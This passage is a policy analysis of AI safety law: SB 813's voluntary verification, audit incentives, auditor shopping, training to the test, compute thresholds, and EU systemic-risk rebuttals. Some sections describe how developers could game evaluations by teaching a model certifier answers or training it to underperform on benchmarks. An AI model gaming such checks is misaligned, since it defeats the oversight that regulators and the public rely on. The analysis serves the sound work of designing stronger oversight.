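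In response, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a presumption of reasonable care, which would protect only developers. The committee then approved the bill 10–0. Under the May text, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Plaintiffs already needed evidence of carelessness, so this was a much larger concession than the change of name suggests.

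The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee later that month. When it returned in January 2026, McNerney had deleted the presumption. The legislature's analyses include no reason for the deletion. The change satisfied neither side. The Consumer Attorneys were still listed as opponents when the Senate voted, and TechNet, a technology trade group, now complained that the framework lacked clear incentives.

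The January version also had the most ambitious measurement requirements, which came close to certifying outcomes. Each certifier would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurable indicators, set targets for them and check whether certified models continued to meet those targets. In June, McNerney replaced this plan with a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. Amendments in July, meant to address feedback from interested groups, added the sentence about the weight of an audit.

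The commission was also gone by August 24. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff had estimated that the work would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry. In the commission's place, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, had the much smaller job of deciding who was qualified to assess AI systems.

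### What the signed law does

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Applicants must show that they can assess an AI system's risks, and must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also set out procedures for suspending these organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

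On August 24 the bill still required verifiers to have no financial dependence on the companies they assessed. Two days later, the legislature replaced that rule with one that let verifiers accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An Assembly summary of the new text still described the verifiers as financially independent. The ban on paying for a particular result is useful, but a verifier can still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

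The same amendments changed what counts as a covered audit. Under the earlier text, auditors would have assessed whether a system met the minimum safety and reliability requirements of state law, but under the final text they assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, distinguished these audits from the work of verification organizations, which it expects to test the models themselves.

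The sentence about lawsuits refers only to "an audit", so courts may have to decide whether it includes a verifier's technical tests. Read literally, it also makes an audit's existence relevant, whatever the audit found. A plaintiff could presumably use a bad report under the same sentence. Even without the sentence, a judge would probably have considered a competent audit relevant to whether a developer took reasonable care. The rules on hearsay and expert testimony can still keep relevant evidence from the jury.

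So the law gives developers little that they didn't already have. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. Fear of lawsuits may turn out to be a stronger incentive. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the bill, warned that voluntary audits could become a practical expectation. The law bars liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard, but a plaintiff with other evidence might still argue that a reasonable developer would have had an audit.

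### Audits that other laws require or reward

SB 813 was supposed to have a companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which was designed to create a public registry of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. For part of 2026, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final version doesn't include that condition. A registry can show who is allowed to call themselves an auditor and which auditors have a record of complaints, but not whether their tests detect dangerous models.

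Illinois's SB 315 requires audits instead of rewarding them. Beginning in 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. According to the analyses on CalMatters, the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, the attorney general can obtain the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

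Auditing whether a company followed its safety framework avoids most of the measurement problem, because the auditor doesn't need to know how dangerous the company's models are. But a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to assess their compliance and whether their safety framework and safeguards are adequate. To judge adequacy, a verifier needs some estimate of the remaining risk, so the bill depends much more on good evaluations than the Illinois law does.

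Texas has a safe harbor that rewards companies for looking for problems. Its AI act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognized risk framework such as NIST's. The company benefits from finding the problem, so the state doesn't have to decide whether a good test score means a model is safe. But the defense applies only to the act's short list of prohibitions, so the family of someone injured by a chatbot can still use the company's test results against it in an ordinary negligence suit.

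### How much assurance an audit provides

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusions. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more access to internal information and staff, so that auditors can check more of the company's claims. Audits at levels 3 and 4 are meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Level 4 would require continuous verification strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries.

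Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as roughly the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers generally, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like level 1, since it relied partly on OpenAI's own answers. During its stay at Anthropic, METR had the kind of access that level 2 calls for, but it focused on how quickly AI was speeding up the company's research.

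A drafter could tie the strength of the protection to these levels. A level 1 audit might serve only as admissible evidence, while a presumption of reasonable care would require at least level 2. But the levels describe only how far an auditor's findings can be trusted. Even if an auditor with complete access to a company proved that it ran every test it had promised, a court would still not know whether those tests could detect a dangerous model.

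### An illustrative example of false passes

Suppose that 5 percent of models are unreasonably dangerous. A certification test catches 60 percent of those and wrongly fails 10 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably dangerous | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Other models | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

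Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent (20/875). But those 20 are 40 percent of the 50 dangerous models, and they all receive the safe harbor's protection.

Those 20 models will also account for a large share of the lawsuits. If each dangerous model injures 50 people a year and each of the others injures one, the 20 dangerous models injure 1,000 people and the 855 others injure 855. The 2.3 percent of certified models that should have failed would then account for more than half of the people injured by certified models. An affirmative defense based on the certificate would defeat all of their claims.

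As ordinary evidence, the same test result does much less damage. Suppose that internal emails and incident reports have convinced a jury that there is a 90 percent chance a model is unreasonably dangerous. A dangerous model passes 40 percent of the time and any other model passes 90 percent of the time, so learning that this one passed should reduce the jury's estimate to:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 80 percent

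The plaintiff can still win, but if the other evidence had left the jury's estimate at 50 percent, the pass would reduce it to about 31 percent and the developer would probably win. A mediocre test can help a jury that weighs it against the other evidence, but it would be a bad basis for immunity.

Similarly, a failed test should not be enough to make a developer liable, because 95 of the 125 models that fail are not unreasonably dangerous. SB 813's ban on liability based solely on failing to meet a standard makes sense for a test like this one.

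A real drafter would not know the 60 percent figure. To estimate what share of dangerous models a test catches, evaluators would need a set of models they already knew, from some other method, to be dangerous. No such set exists for catastrophic risks. Researchers can deliberately train models to have hidden flaws and see whether auditors find them. This helps, but those flaws may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident.

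### Auditor shopping and training to the test

The example also assumes that each developer takes the test once. If the developer of a dangerous model can try three certifiers, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Almost every other model would pass too. A certified model would then have about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 5 percent before testing, and the safe harbor would protect the developers of nearly four-fifths of the dangerous models. In practice, certifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, so further attempts would help less than this calculation implies. But a developer could also improve its chances by choosing the certifier with the easiest test.

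There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories reduced their pollution.

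The danger of an AI model is much harder to remeasure than pollution, so rechecking would be harder for AI, but random assignment and central payment would not be. Anthropic's policy proposals, which California's legislative staff quoted, include government funding or pooled industry funding for evaluators. SB 813 adopts neither and lets developers choose their verifier.

Legislators could also make shopping for certifiers visible by requiring developers to disclose every certification they attempted, including those they abandoned. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have made certifiers report the combined results of their assessments and any corrections they had ordered. Under the signed law, their annual reports cover methods, funding and governance but not results, so a certifier that passed every model it examined would not have to disclose that.

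Training to the test would be harder to detect. If developers know exactly which questions a certifier asks, they can teach a model to answer those questions safely without making it safer elsewhere. Suppose this allowed half of the 30 dangerous models that failed in the example to pass. The safe harbor would then protect 35 of the 50 dangerous models, or 70 percent, and the share of dangerous models among those that passed would rise to about 3.9 percent. The industry would seem to be improving because more models were passing.

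Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Regulators caught the company after independent researchers measured the cars on ordinary roads. A certifier could likewise test models under conditions that resemble normal use, and could also change its questions regularly.

But a developer can fairly object to losing legal protection over a test it was never allowed to see. Driving examiners address this problem by publishing the skills a candidate needs while keeping the route secret. A certifier could likewise publish the dangers it tests for and the level of performance it requires, but not the questions. If a developer challenged a failure in court, the judge could examine the questions under seal, and the certifier would then have to replace them.

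## Setting and revising a compute threshold

A regulator can apply a compute threshold without testing any model, even before a company starts training one. How much the regulator has to know about danger depends on how the law treats models above the threshold.

A compute threshold can serve as a filter, a trigger or a ceiling. A filter selects models for evaluation, and what happens next depends on the results. A trigger attaches duties directly, such as publishing a safety framework. A ceiling forbids training above the threshold. The draft treaty would set a ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause training at 10²⁵ FLOP.

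A compute threshold used as a filter can be rough, because the evaluation that follows corrects some of its mistakes. Heim and Koessler compare this use to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which assesses a contaminant thoroughly only if its concentration has crossed a set level. A threshold used as a ceiling has no second step, so it needs much better evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

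### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their red-team tests. In 2024, the EU's AI Act set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. General-purpose models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but developers can rebut the presumption.

Both thresholds make sense mainly in relation to the models of the time. Heim and Koessler put the training compute of frontier models in mid-2024 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. The EU threshold therefore covered a few existing models, probably including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American threshold covered only future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it.

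Neither threshold was based on tests showing that models become dangerous at that point. The evidence was that compute correlates loosely with capability, and capability with risk, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". In their account, regulators impose duties on these models because they might be dangerous, not because anyone is sure they are. That possibility is enough to justify requiring tests, but it would be weak grounds for a ban.

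The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The evidence for this threshold was even weaker, because researchers had not established scaling laws for specialized biology tools. Such tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many more organizations could exceed the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its main compute threshold survived in state law. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, traces the Illinois threshold to that order.

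### What the state laws count

California, New York and Illinois now use almost identical definitions, but they reached them by different routes.

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute, or fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ | Developers of any covered model |
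| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
| California's SB 53; the amended RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

The first row comes from an analysis by the California State Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains the original RAISE text. The current definitions come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

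Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it similar abilities for much less compute. New York's original law covered such models, but lawmakers removed the clause before it took effect (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, on an optimistic rental price for chips, that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million. At that price, the clause's $5 million threshold corresponds to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7 percent of the main threshold. The current definitions count the original training run and any later modifications. They don't mention the compute used to train the larger model, so probably only the distilled model's own compute counts toward the threshold.

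The amendment also removed the $100 million cost test. At 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so for most developers the cost test would have been harder to meet than the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the amount needed to meet the cost test would have risen to about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Without the cost test, the threshold stays at 10²⁶.

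All three laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Cooley warns that a model can start below the threshold and cross it during later training. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, reasoning that later training usually added about 1 percent to the total and that remeasuring every new version would be impractical. But they wrote before the industry began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, and counting later training too now seems better.

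California's SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a basic report about it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Revenue is easy to check, but it is an even worse guide to danger than compute, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

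A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the compute test, so a company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train has no duties under any of the three laws.

### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. A common estimate is that the amount needed falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Other estimates are about 6, and the highest range from 16 to 60. They differ partly because the factor of 3 is based on how well models predict text, while benchmark scores also reflect better data and later training. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, or when in a model's development to take it.

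If *C*₀ is the compute that an ability needs today and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, the compute it needs after *t* years is

*C* = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

For an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the estimates give:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
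| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. It implies that a small company could reproduce today's frontier model in its office, because sixteen H100 chips could perform 2.8 × 10²² FLOP in about three weeks. The highest estimates may describe short periods when followers caught up quickly rather than a lasting pace. But even if the compute needed fell by only a factor of 3 each year, a developer could reach the same ability after two years with about a ninth of the compute, and none of the three state laws would apply to the model.

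Cheaper chips add to the effect. With efficiency tripling each year and computation per dollar doubling every 2.1 years, a $70 million training run would cost about $4 million two years later.

A newer model doesn't always take more compute to train than the one it replaces. By outside estimates, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier, although GPT-5 did better on most tests.

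The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator who keeps the threshold fixed will therefore have many more models to examine, and will also miss more small models that match the frontier models of a few years earlier.

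A compute ceiling also becomes less restrictive as efficiency improves. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, if efficiency tripled each year, a developer could after two years legally train a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, that figure would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty's drafters can lower the limit, but they would have to do so repeatedly to keep excluding models of the same capability.

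### Compute spent after training

Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model that uses more inference compute, for example by reasoning longer or choosing the best of many attempts, can solve harder problems without more training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 at its best setting than at low reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference could make a model below a training compute threshold as powerful as the models above it, which threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Counting inference compute as well would be difficult because the amount depends on how people use the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer could not know the total before release.

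The effect has limits. According to the same paper, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because performance reaches plateaus that take substantial research to overcome. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and then improved could perform like an unimproved model trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶. They suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements, and do not expect these to let a model match one several generations ahead.

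*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains what regulators lose if developers rely less on ever larger training runs. Officials could track the huge quantities of chips and energy those runs needed, and scaling laws roughly predicted what a run would produce.

### Counting the operations

A regulator still has to find out how much compute was used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation in FLOP is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, processed in training. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers know both numbers but seldom publish either for closed models.

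An outsider can try to estimate the total from the hardware instead. Suppose a company runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 35 percent of full speed, the total is 9.1 × 10²⁵, which is below the state threshold, but at 45 percent it is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. So someone who knew the exact number of chips and days still could not tell whether the law applied.

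Heim and Koessler didn't consider the exact method of counting training compute critical, because training compute was growing about fourfold every year, so an error of 30 percent equals only two or three months of growth. That reasoning is fair for tracking the industry, but a company near the threshold can avoid every duty by choosing the method that gives the lower total.

Published accounts disagree on whether any model has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful above it and reports projections of about 30 by 2027. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says no current model meets the threshold and places it several orders of magnitude above the current generation.

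The state laws require developers to publish a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. A company that calculates 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its new model doesn't have to file anything, and state officials may never see the calculation. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model, but the largest developers run many of their own data centers. New York's regulator can make rules about additional reporting, and could use that power to request the compute figures.

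### Whether to keep the threshold

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Heim and Koessler accept that the relationship could become weaker, but reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's role as a filter, and that the alternatives are worse filters. Nobody can run a capability evaluation on a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark, whereas cutting training compute while using the same methods makes the model less capable. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold automatically exempts universities and small companies.

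This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because an evaluation can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, because nobody evaluates those and the mistake goes uncorrected. There will be more of these dangerous models each year as efficiency rises. Hooker's objection therefore gets stronger the longer a threshold stays the same, and Heim and Koessler's defense depends on someone revising it.

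*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar position. It describes many of the criticisms as reasonable but argues for keeping the threshold and changing the law to close the loopholes.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would avoid several of the problems above, such as deciding whether a distilled model's compute includes its teacher's and how to count the compute used for reinforcement learning. The law could also cover a company's working practices and its internal models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

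The rule still has to specify which companies it covers, and the obvious measures, such as revenue or research spending, track danger less closely than compute does. A small company that trained a very capable model cheaply would not be covered. Large companies with harmless models would have to do extra paperwork, which is a modest burden if the duties are mainly about disclosure. A stricter duty, such as showing that a model is safe to release, would still require evaluating that model.

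The state laws have adopted only part of this idea. Their revenue test reduces the number of companies covered but does not add large developers whose models all fall below 10²⁶. If the laws applied to developers that met either the revenue test or the compute test, instead of both, they would cover large developers as well as the largest models. That seems a better trade-off for laws that mainly require disclosure.

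### Which results should move the number

The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law. The American states have less flexibility. SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the number from 2027. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53's author said an early version let the attorney general adjust the law's scope. Under the final text, California's Department of Technology recommends changes, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

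California's department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor a threshold based on compute over one based on capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to require a federal definition that changes over time and depends on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would track risk more closely, but a developer could not be sure the law covered it until it had trained and tested the model.

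Regulators can use evaluations to set and revise the compute threshold, while still using compute to decide which models the rules cover. To do this, they have to evaluate some models below the threshold, because testing only the models above it can never show that it is too high. They could test a sample of models from just below the threshold down to, say, a tenth of it, including distilled models and those that use a lot of compute at inference.

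| Evaluation result | Change to the threshold |
|---|---|
| A model below the line shows a dangerous ability | Lower it to below that model's compute, with a margin |
| A model below the line becomes dangerous only with heavy inference or later training | Lower it, or add a duty that applies when developers use those methods |
| Many models just above the line show no dangerous ability after thorough testing | Raise it, but keep it below the smallest model known to be dangerous |
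| Dangerous abilities are about as common below the line as above it | Replace compute with another trigger |

Lowering the threshold should take less evidence than raising it, because one convincing demonstration of danger proves more than a test that finds none. Even if ten independent models just above the threshold all passed a perfect test, the 95 percent confidence limit would still allow for as many as a quarter of similar models being dangerous. An uplift study could also support raising the threshold by showing that models of a given size add little to what people can do without them. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory would not be enough, because its uncertainty interval included a relative risk above 2.

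The safety margin in a compute threshold depends on how long the next revision will take. Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP shows a dangerous ability. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer could reach that ability with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after two. A regulator who can revise the threshold every year might set it at 10²⁵, while a legislature that needs two years to act should choose about 4 × 10²⁴. The slower procedure therefore places duties on a larger number of harmless models until the next revision.

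Regulators will also want to raise the threshold when it covers more developers than they can supervise. Heim and Koessler consider this a legitimate reason but warn that acting on it means accepting more risk. Regulators should state this reason openly instead of presenting the change as a finding that the models are safe. Alternatively, they could keep the threshold where it is and reduce the duties for models that have passed a thorough evaluation.

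## Rebutting or overriding the EU presumption of systemic risk

A developer whose model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the extra duties shouldn't apply. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold. Compute is a poor proxy for capability, so both procedures let evidence about a particular model override its compute figure. They differ in who must supply that evidence and in what happens when it is inconclusive.

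### What the law presumes

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a model classified as posing systemic risk (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

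The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other rather than measuring how dangerous they are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the required level will change as models improve. A model that can break into hospital networks today will still be able to attack the same networks in three years, but by then it may be too far behind the most advanced models to meet the definition.

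A ranking is easier to measure, because comparisons between models on the same test are fairly dependable. But a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lags behind the leading models, without showing that it is safe.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to how a dispute would go.

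### From the compute estimate to a decision

Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate its total training compute before the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips by then anyway. Article 52, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains the method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep tracking compute during training and after release, in case later work pushes the model past it.

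Providers submit any rebuttal with the notification, often before there is a model to test. Waiting for real test results could make them miss the two-week deadline, so the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results, for example from scaling laws. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, design, training data and expected use of tools.

The provider bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also notes. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the Commission will consider whether those arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so inconclusive tests leave it in place. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP should have an easier case than one at 10²⁶.

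A provider can't avoid the classification by showing that safeguards such as filters block dangerous requests, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk rather than as proof that there is none. In principle, a model could have high-impact capabilities and still pose no systemic risk for some other reason, but the guidelines give no example. A provider might try arguing that very few people will use the model, since the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market.

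Submitting a rebuttal doesn't suspend the duties. They apply from the moment the model has high-impact capabilities, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and let it see the file and respond.

The Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal is provisional, and the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or if the information the provider supplied turns out to have been incomplete or misleading. This matters most for rebuttals based on forecasts, since a model that performs much better than predicted would presumably count as a substantial change.

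The Act also lets a provider ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated its model under the separate procedure for overriding the threshold. The Act gives no such right to a provider whose rebuttal failed, though that provider could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### A narrow model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A company that plans to train a translation model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may not need to rebut the presumption, because the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But it excludes models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks. One of its examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

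A translation model this large is harder to classify, because a model that can translate contracts, medical notes and software manuals has probably learned something about law, medicine and computing. If it can also answer questions and write simple programs, the company may have to accept that it is general-purpose and try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk instead.

| Evidence | What the company would want it to show | Where the Commission could object |
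|---|---|---|
| Forecast from smaller versions, if training has not begun | The finished model will stay far behind the leaders | Some abilities may appear only at full scale |
| General benchmarks, with leading models on the same harness | Much lower scores outside translation | The company chose tests that its model does badly on |
| The same benchmarks after light fine-tuning | Other abilities stay weak when testers try to bring them out | More data or better prompts might have brought them out |
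| Hacking and biology tests without safeguards | No ability close to that of the leading models | Too few trials, or too little effort |

The dispute would probably center on elicitation. A translation model may do badly at programming only because nobody has trained it to follow programming instructions, and a customer might fix that with little effort. The Commission could reject the rebuttal for that reason without running a test of its own.

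The company would also have some good evidence. The law firm Crowell counts a handful of models that have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least five times the compute used for this one. If the fine-tuned model scored 30 points below the leaders on every general benchmark, a few broken questions would hardly matter. The company should probably win with a gap that large, but not with one of three points.

### Designating a model below the threshold

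The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

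Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
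- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations clearly requires anyone to test the model. The annex doesn't specify how to weight the criteria, so the Commission could base much of its case on size and popularity.

CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposes using the number of users as a key indicator. Counting users is much easier than measuring danger. The number of users matters for harms such as mass manipulation, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can help a few people build a weapon.

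### A distilled model with strong hacking results

Suppose a start-up trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and reports 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The small model is almost as good as the leading models at finding and exploiting software flaws, but well behind them at most other tasks.

The Commission would probably check the compute figure first. Under one of the Act's recitals, that figure includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a larger model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Generating 3 trillion tokens for the start-up would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the start-up had left this out, its actual total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

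The Commission could then designate the model because the start-up had failed to notify it. The duties would apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the start-up could face a fine. The Commission would not have to prove anything about hacking for any of this.

If the 5 × 10²⁴ figure is correct, the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The start-up would argue that being good at one thing doesn't make its model equivalent. The Commission could answer that the Act itself refers to offensive cyber capabilities, including discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out. The text supports either reading, so a court might have to decide.

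| Evidence | What the Commission would want it to show | Where the start-up could object |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with leading models on the same harness | Similar success rates | The model had seen the answers in training |
| Attacks on realistic simulated networks | The model can complete an attack without expert help | Real networks have defenders and monitoring |
| Uplift study with novices | People achieve more with it than with the best alternative | The study left out open-weight models that offer the same help |
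| User records | Wide reach in the EU | Most users never use the model for hacking |

The Commission has the burden of proof here, but showing that the model can hack takes much less testing than showing that a model lacks an ability, which is what the translation company must do.

The Commission's harder problem is finding the model in time. The start-up doesn't have to notify anyone, and its duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. According to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of the AI Act, early notice is especially important for open-source models because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release. Yet the Commission gets no early notice of a small open-weight model with dangerous abilities, so people all over the world may have copies by the time it designates the model.

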